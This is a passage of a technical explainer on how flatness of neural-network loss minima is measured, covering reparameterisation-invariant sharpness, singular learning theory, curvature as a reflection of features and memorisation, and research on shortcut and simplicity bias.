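With squared error, *F* is the output's gradient times its own transpose, averaged over the examples. In the two-weight network, the gradient is (*w*₂, *w*₁), so the squared norm is (2*w*₁*w*₂)² = 4 at both points.

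| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (100, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue of the Hessian | 2 | about 10,000 |
| Adaptive sharpness (top eigenvalue of the adjusted Hessian) | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness, second layer | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Fisher–Rao norm | 4 | 4 |

A measure that doesn't depend on how the weights are written can also miss real differences between networks. The Fisher–Rao norm measures only the effect of growing or shrinking all the weights together. In a ReLU network with no bias terms, trained with squared error, it equals the number of layers times the root-mean-square output. Networks that fit the training data exactly all have the same outputs on it, so the norm is the same for any two of equal depth, however differently they behave on other data.

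### Symmetries that remain

A symmetry here is a change to the weights that leaves the function the same, and rescaling is one example. The table shows how several changes affect each measure, with relative flatness computed at the final layer. The change in the last row, doubling the outputs, keeps the predicted labels the same but makes the network more confident, so it is not a true symmetry.

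| Change to the network | Top eigenvalue | Adaptive sharpness | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale two layers | changes | same | same | same |
| Rotate the queries and keys of an attention layer | same | changes | same | same |
| Add one vector to every row of the classifier | same | changes | same | same |
| Double the outputs, with cross-entropy loss | changes | changes | changes | changes |

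Rescaling a single hidden unit also leaves the repaired measures unchanged, except that it changes relative flatness when the unit feeds the chosen layer. Petzka and colleagues correct for this by first dividing each feature that feeds the layer by its spread over the training data.

The scale of the outputs matters because cross-entropy keeps falling as a correct classifier grows more confident. In a two-class model with a single weight *w* and loss log(1 + e^(−*w*)), raising *w* from 5 to 10 changes no predicted label, but the curvature falls from about 0.0066 to 0.000045. Adaptive sharpness multiplies these values by *w*², which gives 0.17 and 0.0045. A network can therefore become much "flatter" just by training for longer. Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the outputs for each input by their standard deviation across the classes, and they reported sharpness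 both with and without the correction.

Attention layers, the main component of the transformers behind current language models, cause a different problem. An attention layer scores pairs of words using the product of a query matrix *Q* and a key matrix *K*, and only the product *QK*ᵀ affects the output. Replacing *Q* with *QA*⁻¹ and *K* with *KA*ᵀ, where *A* is any invertible matrix of the right size, leaves this product unchanged. Adaptive sharpness accounts for this change when *A* only stretches or shrinks each dimension, but da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out in *Hide & Seek* that it does not when *A* mixes the dimensions.

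For example, suppose the query weights and key weights are both (1, 0), the score is their dot product, and the loss is ½(score − 1)². Rotating both by 45 degrees changes each to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the score at 1. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian stays at 2, but the one for adaptive sharpness falls from 2 to 1. With 64 dimensions, a common size for one attention head, a rotation can reduce it from 2 to 1/32. Scaling by the size of the weights therefore removes the dependence on rescaling but introduces a dependence on rotation.

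Da Silva and colleagues calculate that these symmetries make half of the dimensions redundant in an attention layer with square matrices.

Their remedy, geodesic sharpness, treats all equivalent settings of the weights as one point. It replaces the usual length of a step with one that no choice of *A* can alter:

length² = trace[(*Q*ᵀ*Q*)⁻¹ Δ*Q*ᵀΔ*Q*] + trace[(*K*ᵀ*K*)⁻¹ Δ*K*ᵀΔ*K*]

This is the matrix version of dividing each change by the size of its weight. The measure takes the largest rise in loss along geodesics, the straightest paths in the resulting curved space, ignoring directions that don't affect the function. Replacing geodesics with straight lines reduces the measure to existing forms of adaptive sharpness. In tests on transformers, the new measure correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap, though the sign of the correlation differed between tasks.

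Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, takes a related approach. Quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian after all equivalent settings have been merged into one point. For a network with one output that fits its data exactly under squared error, Miyagawa proved that

average squared slope of the output with respect to the input ≤ constant × quotient flatness

The constant depends on the size of the first layer's weights, the length of the shortest training input, and how closely the merged space tracks changes in the first layer. If new inputs fall close enough to the training inputs, a small slope limits the test error. This links flatness to generalisation in a way that still holds when the weights are rescaled, but the result does not cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

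After equivalent weight settings are merged, curvature still depends on the choice of coordinates. The two-weight network reduces to the single number *p* = *w*₁*w*₂, with loss ½(*p* − 1)² and curvature 1. Describing the same function by *q* = *p*³ changes the curvature at the minimum to 1/9. Da Silva and colleagues tried two ways of measuring length and got similar results. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) argues for the Fisher matrix as the natural choice, because it measures a step by its effect on the predictions. At an exact fit under squared error, however, the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix up to a constant factor, so curvature relative to the Fisher matrix is the same at every such minimum, in every direction that affects the training outputs.

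### When a shortcut in the calculation changes the measure

Relative flatness is expensive to compute, so researchers have used a simpler upper bound for the last layer of a classifier. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this proxy can change when the function does not. For one example with features *h*, classifier weights *W* and predicted probabilities *p*, the two quantities are

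exact: ‖*h*‖² × trace(*W*ᵀ*PW*), where *P* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ

proxy: ‖*h*‖² × ‖*W*‖² × (1 − ‖*p*‖²)

Adding the same vector to every row of *W* adds the same number to every class score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between the scores, so the predictions stay the same. The exact measure also stays the same, but the proxy can grow without limit because it depends on ‖*W*‖².

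Suppose there are two classes and one feature, with *h* = 1 and classifier weights 1 and −1. The exact value and the proxy are then both 0.42. Adding 10 to each weight gives 11 and 9, which leaves the probabilities and the exact value unchanged but raises the proxy to about 42. Less artificial changes also affect the proxy. Setting the weights of one class to zero is a standard way of writing a classifier, and Opazo proved that this doubles the proxy on average, compared with weights whose rows average to zero.

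This matters most when researchers include the proxy in the training loss to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo took 45 trained models, made a shifted copy of each with a proxy 100 times as large, and gave both versions one identical training step that included the proxy. Every pair gave different predictions after the step, although their probabilities had been the same before it. In five image classifiers trained end to end, the largest difference in a predicted probability was at least 0.99. Such an experiment therefore changes the function in a way that depends on how the weights are written.

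Subtracting the average row from every row before computing the proxy fixes this, because it gives the lowest value that any shifted version of the classifier can have. With this correction, the paired models had the same proxy value to within rounding error.

Opazo chose the factor of 100 to make the effect visible. In image classifiers as normally stored, the proxy began only 10–12% above its corrected value, and weight decay reduced the difference during training. The corrected proxy is also a loose bound, about 100 times the exact value in small transformers trained on modular addition.

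### Level directions and features

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes flatness that comes from redundant weights from flatness that belongs to the function. The two look the same in the Hessian, but removing symmetries separates them. The two-weight network has the first kind. Its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue because moving along the curve *w*₁*w*₂ = 1 does not change the network's output for any input. In the cow-and-camel model, the flatness belongs to the function, since moving along the flat direction changes the answer for a cow on a beach.

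The repaired measures do vary along that second direction, unlike the raw curvature:

| Weights (animal, background) | Top eigenvalue | Adaptive sharpness | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (½, ½) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The mixed solution scores better on both repaired measures because they take the size of the weights into account, as the PAC-Bayes bound did. A solution that relies on the animal still gets the same score as one that relies on the background, because the two features are interchangeable in the training photographs.

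## The view that the shape of a minimum reflects the features inside the network

One proposal is that the curvature at a minimum reflects how many features the network uses, how large they are, and how much they overlap. For a network that fits its data exactly under squared error, this follows from a short calculation. Researchers disagree about how much it explains.

### From curvature to features

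Take a network with one output and the loss ½(output − target)², averaged over the training examples. For each example *x*, let *g*(*x*) be the gradient of the output (not of the loss) with respect to the weights. Differentiating the loss twice gives

Hessian = average of *g*(*x*)*g*(*x*)ᵀ + average of (output − target) × (second derivatives of the output)

At a perfect fit, the output equals the target on every example, so the second term is zero. The entry for weights *i* and *j* is then the average of *g*ᵢ(*x*)*g*ⱼ(*x*) over the training data.

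In a model whose output is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the feature that weight multiplies. The diagonal of the Hessian therefore holds the average square of each feature. The other entries hold the average product of two features, which measures their overlap and is zero when the features are orthogonal.

In the cow-and-camel model, the animal feature *a* and the background feature *b* are always 1 or −1, so each has an average square of 1. If they agree in every photograph, their average product is also 1, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. (They were 4 and 0 before because that loss had no factor of ½.) If 5% of the photographs instead show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the average product falls to 0.9, and the eigenvalues become 1.9 and 0.1. The loss is no longer flat in the direction that trades one feature for the other, because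 the trade now causes errors on those photographs.

In a deep network, the gradient for a weight is a product of two numbers:

gradient for the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* = (activation of unit *j*) × (sensitivity of the output to the input of unit *i*)

So a feature in an early layer adds to the curvature only to the extent that the later layers use it.

### Flatness from discarded information

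*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) and *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) developed this idea in posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The aim was to use an AI system's architecture, loss and training data to predict what goals it would acquire. Training is probably more likely to end up in a broad basin than a narrow one, so it would help to know which internal structures make a basin broad. Rohin Shah, commenting on Hebbar's post, gave the example of predicting whether a trained system would be deceptive, but did not find the evidence that training tends to end up in flat basins conclusive. Bushnaq wrote under the other post that the work was far from supporting any concrete claim about goals.

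Hebbar started from the earlier count, in which *N* weights and *k* training examples leave a surface of *N* − *k* dimensions. This count assumes the *k* output gradients are linearly independent. If some are linear combinations of the others, the Hessian has fewer than *k* positive eigenvalues, and the minimum is flat in more directions.

Hebbar argued that such dependence usually arises when a network discards information. Suppose 100 photographs of cows produce identical activations at some layer. The network's computation after that layer is then the same for all of them, so their gradients are the same for every later weight. If only 20 weights come before the layer, the 100 gradients span at most 21 dimensions, and the photographs contribute at most 21 positive eigenvalues instead of 100.

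The argument applies to any discarded information, useful or not. A network could reduce all 100 photographs to "cow-shaped" or to "mostly green", and the minimum would be flatter in either case.

Hebbar's first experiments, with about 20 weights and four training examples, gave the idea little support. The number of level directions did not seem to predict which solution training found. In further tests, larger networks were less likely to reach solutions with extra level directions, and Hebbar could not explain why. *Broad Basins and Data Compression* similarly reports that small networks usually ended with slightly fewer level directions than the maximum possible. One commenter suggested that the size of the non-zero eigenvalues might matter too.

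McDougall and colleagues included the sizes of the features. In one of their examples, the output is a weighted sum of a constant, the input *x* and cos *x*. If the inputs are spread evenly between −π and π, these three features are orthogonal, and the curvatures are their average squares, which are 1, about 3.3 and 0.5. When features overlap, each eigenvector of the Hessian describes a combination of them, and these combinations are orthogonal. A basin is broad if there are few such combinations or if they are small.

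### What counts as a feature

Spencer Becker-Kahn raised several objections in comments on both posts. The calculation by McDougall and colleagues treats the output as a single number, but a classifier has one output per class. In general, at a minimum of the loss with respect to the outputs,

Hessian = average of *J*ᵀ*MJ*

where *J* has one row of gradients for each output and *M* holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. With squared error, *M* is the identity matrix and the outputs' contributions simply add up. Other losses can weight the outputs differently or mix them.

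Becker-Kahn later agreed that the choice of loss mattered less than it had first seemed, but it can still change the eigenvalues a great deal. With cross-entropy, curvature shrinks as a network grows more confident, as in the earlier two-class model, even if its features stay the same. The second term in the Hessian also remains, because the fit is never exact.

The more serious objection is about what "feature" means. Becker-Kahn asked whether the post had just defined a feature as an entry in the gradient of the output. If so, curvature depends on features by definition, and we learn nothing about features such as fur or grass. Bushnaq answered that a feature is a function from the input to the activation of a neuron, or of a combination of neurons, which is how interpretability researchers use the word. But he also called the calculation only a "suggestive hint" that orthogonality is the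 right way to separate features. Becker-Kahn similarly suggested that Hebbar's argument might be a definition of information loss rather than a discovery about its effects.

Later work partly answers this objection by starting with structures that researchers can find without computing the Hessian. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified three that create level directions:

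- The activations in a layer are linearly dependent over the training data.
- The sensitivities of the output to the units in a layer are linearly dependent.
- Several ReLUs switch on and off for exactly the same examples.

When a layer's features are linearly dependent across the training data, every unit in the next layer can change its incoming weights along the dependence without changing its total input. If the next layer has 512 units, one dependence gives 512 directions in which the training loss is flat. Exact dependence is rare in real networks, but a near-dependence produces directions that are almost flat.

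These mathematical features may not match ones that people would recognise. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tested a method that rewrites a network's activations to remove such redundancy. The result was easier to interpret than a standard decomposition for a small transformer that did modular addition and for a small image classifier, but not for language models.

A dependence can also hold on the training data and fail elsewhere. In the cow-and-camel photographs, *a* − *b* is always zero, so the weight on that combination can change without affecting the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay pushes such weights towards zero, so the network ignores kinds of variation absent from the training data. In this model, the result is the mixed solution (½, ½), which outputs 0 for a cow on a beach.

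### Shared features and memorised examples

Because the Hessian is an average over examples, features used by many examples should have more curvature than features used by few. Suppose all 50,000 training examples use one feature, and one memorised example also relies on a direction of its own. If the gradients are equally long and the two directions are orthogonal, the shared direction has 50,000 times the curvature. The memorised example's gradient would have to be about 224 times as long for the two curvatures to be equal.

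Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found this pattern in large networks. Previous researchers had associated memorised examples with high curvature, but they measured the curvature for each example separately. Merullo and colleagues argued that the steep direction differs from one memorised example to the next, so averaging over the data makes those directions flatter than the directions that many examples share.

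They sorted directions in a language model's weights by an approximation of this average curvature. In one layer of a model with 7 billion weights, the 10% of directions with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text than to memorised text. The half with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised text. Removing low-curvature directions greatly reduced the model's recitation of memorised passages. It also damaged arithmetic and recall of facts, but logical reasoning mostly survived. Low-curvature directions therefore seem to have narrow uses, which include some useful skills as well as reciting memorised text.

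Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, repeated the test on a small image classifier without approximating each layer's matrix. They used the Fisher matrix, which is the first term of the Hessian when the loss is cross-entropy. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training set, which the network could learn only by memorising them. Keeping about 45 of the highest-curvature directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary images, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. In the last layer, this method could not separate performance on the two kinds of image.

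The separation also depended on the data used to compute the matrix. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, directions computed from correctly labelled images separated the real task from the memorised labels in a late layer. Including the mislabelled images weakened the separation.

These experiments are probably the best evidence that curvature is related to the features in real networks. But they compare directions within one network, so they don't show that a flatter network has better features than a sharper one. They also separate widely used features from rarely used ones, which is different from separating the animal from the background. If every cow stands on grass, the grass is a shared feature too, and a network that relies on it will have high curvature in that direction.

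### Measuring size when some directions are level

The eigenvalues also seem to offer a simple way to calculate basin volume. With curvatures of 1 and 100 and a loss threshold of 0.5, the basin is an ellipse with half-widths 1 and 0.1, so its area is about 0.31. In general, the volume is proportional to

1 / √(product of the eigenvalues)

A single zero eigenvalue makes the estimated volume infinite, and the million-weight network from earlier typically has 950,000 of them. Adding a small constant to every eigenvalue keeps the estimate finite, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. Making the constant 100 times smaller multiplies the estimated volume by 10 for each zero eigenvalue, or by 10 to the power 950,000 in total.

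Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid infinite volumes by weighting each point by its probability under the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. The volume is then the chance that a randomly initialised network lands in the region. They mostly define the region by how similar a network's predictions are to the trained network's, rather than by low loss. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimated the chance at one in 10 to the power 360 million. Networks that overfitted their training data occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well.

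Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, looks instead at how fast the volume shrinks as the loss threshold ε falls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the theory to individual minima. Near a minimum, the volume is approximately

volume(ε) = *c* × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(*m* − 1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and *m* is the multiplicity, which is usually less important. The volume here covers only a limited neighbourhood of the minimum, so flat directions don't make it infinite.

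| Loss near the minimum | Volume shrinks like | λ |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | ε | 1 |
| *w*₁², with *w*₂ having no effect | ε^½ | ½ |
| *w*₁⁴, with one weight | ε^¼ | ¼ |
| *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ | ε^¼ | ¼ |
| *w*₁²*w*₂² | ε^½ × log(1/ε) | ½ |

The first two rows show the simplest case, in which each direction with positive curvature adds ½ to the learning coefficient λ and each level direction adds nothing, so λ is half the number of positive eigenvalues. The last three rows show why counting eigenvalues isn't enough in general. Their second derivatives are all zero at the origin, but the loss still rises in some directions, and λ depends on how quickly it rises. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the last of these functions as its example of a multiplicity of 2.

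The learning coefficient, λ, is also related to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument about description length. Lau and colleagues interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to describe the weights when the tolerated error is halved. If λ is 1,000, each halving requires about 1,000 more bits.

Lau and colleagues proved that the learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The objection of Dinh and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to it, and the two-weight network has λ = ½ at both (1, 1) and (100, 0.01). But this invariance is possible because the size of the curvature affects the constant *c* and not λ. The wide and narrow parabolas, with curvatures of 1 and 100, also both have λ = ½. A lower learning coefficient means more freedom to change the weights, but most researchers measure something else when they call one minimum flatter than another.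 The learning coefficient doesn't distinguish the cow-and-camel solutions either, since λ is ½ at every point on their line.

The exact definition requires ε to approach zero, a limit that trained networks never reach. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with the loss *c*²*w*² + *w*⁴, where *c* is small. If *c* = 0.01, the two terms are equal at *w* = 0.01, where each is 10⁻⁸. When the threshold ε is well above 10⁻⁸, the volume shrinks as if λ were ¼. The exact value, ½, describes how the volume shrinks only when ε is well below 10⁻⁸. Bushnaq and colleagues propose measuring the coefficient λ at a chosen threshold, but they say that choosing the threshold is an open problem.

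The theory predicts which solutions Bayesian learning favours. According to *Patterning* (2026), when two solutions have equal loss, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient, λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) approximates the advantage in log probability as the difference in λ times log *n*, where *n* is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 1 makes the solution with the lower λ about 50,000 times as probable, ignoring constants. *Math for AI safety* describes whether the theory also predicts what gradient descent finds as a central open question.

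To estimate the coefficient, Lau and colleagues sample weights near the trained ones and measure the average rise in loss:

estimated λ = (*n* / log *n*) × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the trained weights)

In linear networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates matched the known values. In an image classifier whose true values are unknown, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy. As with Keskar and colleagues' experiment on batch size, this doesn't show that one caused the other.

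Researchers have since applied the method to models of up to 9 billion weights. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), no one had, at that scale, compared the estimates with an independently identified mechanism inside the model, established how far the sampled weights should move, or separated the estimate from what the Fisher matrix already measures.

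### A strong feature and a weak one

Even when we know exactly which features a network uses, two reasonable measures of sharpness can favour different ones. Consider a small network with

output = *a* × *u*₁*v*₁ + *b* × *u*₂*v*₂

Here *a* = 2 is the size of a strong feature and *b* = 1 is the size of a weak one. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(output − 1)². The network can fit the target with either feature or with both.

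The gradient of the output with respect to (*u*₁, *v*₁, *u*₂, *v*₂) is (2*v*₁, 2*u*₁, *v*₂, *u*₂). With only one training target, the Hessian has a single positive eigenvalue, the squared length of this gradient:

top eigenvalue = 4(*u*₁² + *v*₁²) + (*u*₂² + *v*₂²)

Suppose the weights are balanced, so that *u*₁ = *v*₁ and *u*₂ = *v*₂. Using only the strong feature requires *u*₁ = *v*₁ = 0.71 and gives a curvature of 4, while using only the weak feature requires *u*₂ = *v*₂ = 1 and gives a curvature of 2. The weak feature requires larger weights, but a small change in them affects the output less.

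Adaptive sharpness multiplies each Hessian entry by the sizes of its two weights. If a share *s* of the output comes from the strong feature, the top eigenvalue of this rescaled Hessian is

2*s*² + 2(1 − *s*)²

The sizes of the features have dropped out, leaving only their contributions to the output.

| Solution | *u*₁ = *v*₁ | *u*₂ = *v*₂ | Top eigenvalue | Rescaled top eigenvalue | Squared norm of the weights |
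|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 0.71 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Equal contributions | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weak feature only | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ordinary curvature is lowest for the weak feature, the rescaled curvature is lowest for the even mixture, and the norm is lowest for the strong feature. The learning coefficient is ½ for all three. If the strong feature is the grass and the weak one is the animal, the flattest solution could be the animal or a mixture of the two, depending on the measure. (Which solution training finds is a separate question.)

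The ordinary curvature also depends on the units of the input. Halving the strong feature's input values makes *a* = 1, and the first and last solutions then both have a curvature of 2. The rescaled curvature doesn't change, but we can't use it to determine which feature the network uses when it uses only one.

### Many features at once

Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a larger version of this model, called a diagonal linear network. Each input feature *x*ᵢ has two weights, *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ, and the output is the sum of *x*ᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ. The product βᵢ = *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ is the feature's coefficient, which determines how much the network relies on that feature.

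They calculated sharpness for features that all have the same size and don't overlap. With a scaling chosen to remove the effect of unbalanced weights, average-case sharpness (corresponding to the trace) is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness (corresponding to the top eigenvalue) is proportional to the largest absolute coefficient. Scaling by the size of each weight, as in ordinary adaptive sharpness, replaces the absolute coefficients with their squares.

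Suppose one network has coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Leaving out common factors, the measures are:

| Measure | One feature | Four features | Flatter network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, special scaling | 1 | 1.6 | one feature |
| Worst case, special scaling | 1 | 0.4 | four features |
| Average case, scaled by weight size | 1 | 0.64 | four features |
| Worst case, scaled by weight size | 1 | 0.16 | four features |

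The first measure therefore favours a network that relies mostly on a few features, while the others favour one that relies on many. The first measure is the useful one if only one feature determines the right answer, but worst-case sharpness is a better guide if all four matter about equally.

The assumption of no overlap can't hold exactly when there are more features than training examples, which is the case of interest. The formula for the trace still holds because the trace depends only on the features' sizes, but the top eigenvalue also depends on their overlap. In the two-feature network, the features overlap completely, so their contributions to the top eigenvalue add up.

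Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 of these networks on a task with 200 features, 90% of them irrelevant. They varied the learning rate and the starting weights and trained every network to almost zero loss. The trace with the special scaling had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, and predicted it better than the ordinary trace. The trace and the top eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian could rank the networks in opposite orders. The researchers had chosen the successful measure knowing that few features mattered. They couldn't choose a measure this way for an image classifier or a language model, because no one knows in advance how many features matter there or how they overlap.

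## The view that flat minima hold simple features, including shortcuts

Researchers usually can't list all the features that an image classifier could use. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, avoided this problem by building training images in which several known features each predicted the label perfectly. Their networks almost always used colour. They also reported that solutions relying on colour lie in flatter parts of the loss landscape than solutions relying on harder features. If that is true in general, a network at a flat minimum probably relies on a simple feature. Shortcuts are often simple, so flatness could then be a warning that the network has learned one.

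### Four cues that fit equally well

The researchers took images from dSprites, a collection of drawings of single shapes on a black background, and added colour. They tested four features, which they call cues: colour, shape, scale and orientation. In the training images, all the cues changed together. For example, class 1 might contain only small white squares, class 2 medium red ellipses and class 3 large green triangles. This is the same ambiguity as with the cows on grass, but with more features.

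Test images that mix the cues show which one a network uses. Given a small red triangle, a network that relies on scale answers 1, one that relies on colour answers 2, and one that relies on shape answers 3. For each cue, the researchers measured how often a network's answers matched that cue across all combinations. A network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for every other cue, because each of the other cues agrees with colour one time in three.

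The researchers trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% for every other cue, while ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When they left colour out of the set of cues, the networks relied mainly on scale.

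The results were less clear for photographs of faces. When ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But no cue accounted for all their accuracy, so the networks were probably also using something the researchers had not labelled.

### Judging flatness from a picture

Training on the ambiguous images almost never produces a network that relies on orientation. To get one, Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20 on the full collection, in which the cues vary independently, with orientation as the label. They did the same for the other cues, including colour. A network that fits its cue on the full collection also fits the ambiguous images, so it solves the original task too.

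They then moved each network's weights along two random directions and plotted the loss on the ambiguous images. The surface around the colour solution was wide and flat, while the one around the orientation solution was a narrow, steep valley. With faces, the ethnicity solution was only slightly flatter than the age solution. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) reports a similar contrast for handwritten digits, with a flat surface after training on images that contained a shortcut and a valley after training on images without one. That comparison involves two sets of training data, though, and therefore two different loss landscapes.

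Pictures like these are weak evidence. In a network with *N* weights, the average curvature along a random direction is the trace of the Hessian divided by *N*, so the plots show little about the steepest direction, and comparing two minima along that direction can reverse their ranking. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) compares a minimum found by SGD with one found by Adam, another optimiser. Researchers often compare two minima by plotting the loss along the line between them, but cross-sections along each solution's steepest direction showed that the SGD solution was in fact flatter.

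The plots also don't use a measure that is unaffected by rescaling, and they don't separate the effect of the feature from that of the network's confidence. Colour is the easiest cue to fit, so the colour network may simply have become more confident, which lowers the curvature of cross-entropy whatever the feature. The orientation network may have had some training error left, which alone could make its solution look steep. In a separate experiment described below, none of the networks that Scimeca and colleagues tried could fully fit the orientation labels.

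In an appendix, they also estimated the average curvature around each solution by measuring how much random steps of different lengths raised the loss. On dSprites, the estimate for orientation rose quickly with distance, while the other three cues had smoother surfaces. On the faces, gender had the steepest surface, even though networks relied on it more than on age. These results support the claim that the orientation solution was sharp, but not a general rule that the cues networks rely on most have the flattest minima.

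### Perturbing, retraining and connecting solutions

Scimeca and colleagues also compared the solutions' basins of attraction by size. The basin of attraction for a cue is the set of starting points from which training ends at a solution that uses the cue. The term usually doesn't mean a region of low loss, which is also called a basin. To measure the basin for shape, for example, they added a random change to the weights of the shape solution, trained the network for 50 passes through the ambiguous images, and checked whether it still relied on shape. They used the size of the smallest change that made it stop relying on shape as their measure of the basin.

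The colour solution went back to colour even after large changes. The others gradually switched to colour as the changes grew. The colour basin was the largest, followed by shape, scale and orientation. On the faces the order was ethnicity, gender and age, but the retrained networks hadn't settled on a clear cue after 50 passes.

This test partly measures the same thing as the original experiment. A large enough random change erases what the network has learned, so retraining is much like training from a random start, which we already know leads the network to learn colour. For the other cues, the test measures how much noise it takes to erase them. That amount also depends on the size of the weights, since a change of length 1 does less damage to a network with large weights.

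In another test, they looked for paths between solutions along which the loss on the ambiguous images stays close to zero. Each path was a curve of the form

weights(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²*A* + 2*t*(1 − *t*)*M* + *t*²*B*

where *A* and *B* are the two solutions, *t* runs from 0 to 1, and *M* is a third point that bends the curve. Along most of the paths, the network switched from one cue to the other once, and quickly. Between colour and orientation, it relied on colour until close to the orientation end. The researchers took this as a sign that colour solutions are more abundant.

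In the cow-and-camel model, a simple version of such a path is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The output for a cow on a beach is *w*₁ − *w*₂, which changes sign at the midpoint because the two features are interchangeable. A switch close to one end of a path therefore suggests an imbalance between the features, but the length of one curve is a crude guide to volume in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The paths also show that solutions using different cues can belong to the same connected region of low loss, in which case the basin as a whole doesn't determine which feature the network uses.

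### How simple is each cue?

The researchers explained the networks' reliance on colour in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No one can compute it exactly, so they substituted the number of weights a network needed to fit each cue's labels with less than 1% training error, which they measured by training versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels.

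| Cue | Rank by reliance | Rank by basin of attraction | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

Ranking the cues by complexity exactly matches the order in which networks rely on them, while ranking them by basin size swaps scale and shape. Four cues can be ordered in 24 ways, so the exact match is unlikely to be luck, but one set of drawings is not much to generalise from. Simplicity is therefore a better predictor of which cue networks use than this measure of basin size. The evidence that flatness is related to which cue they use is weaker still.

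### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that fit the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simpler when a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy possible from it. If all positive examples have high values of the feature and all negative ones have low values, one piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five stripes, the boundary needs four.

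In one of their data sets, each example had 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 striped. Any one coordinate was enough to predict the label. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled the values of a coordinate between examples. Shuffling the simple one reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made almost no difference.

The networks still relied only on the simple coordinate in another version of the data, where that coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the examples. Using it alone limited accuracy to 95%, while the striped coordinates still allowed 100%. So simplicity bias can also lower accuracy on in-distribution data.

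This result is hard to reconcile with the argument that flat minima have wide margins. Shah and colleagues point out that a boundary using all the features would be further from the training examples than the one the networks learned. If flat minima have wide margins, then flat solutions should combine many features, and a solution that uses only the single simple feature should be at a sharper minimum. The mixed solution in the cow-and-camel model was also flatter by the repaired measures of sharpness. So in some cases, flat minima must lack wide margins, simple features, or both.

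Where does simplicity bias come from? One explanation is that it is there before training starts. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven bits and return one. Such a function is a list of 128 outputs, one for each possible input, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible lists. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each one computed. The results were consistent with an earlier bound on the probability *P*(*f*) of getting a function *f*:

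*P*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the complexity of the list, estimated by how well it compresses, and *a* and *b* are constants that do not depend on *f*. If *a* = 1, adding 30 bits of complexity lowers the limit by a factor of about a billion. Because this is an upper limit, it rules out common complex functions but allows rare simple ones.

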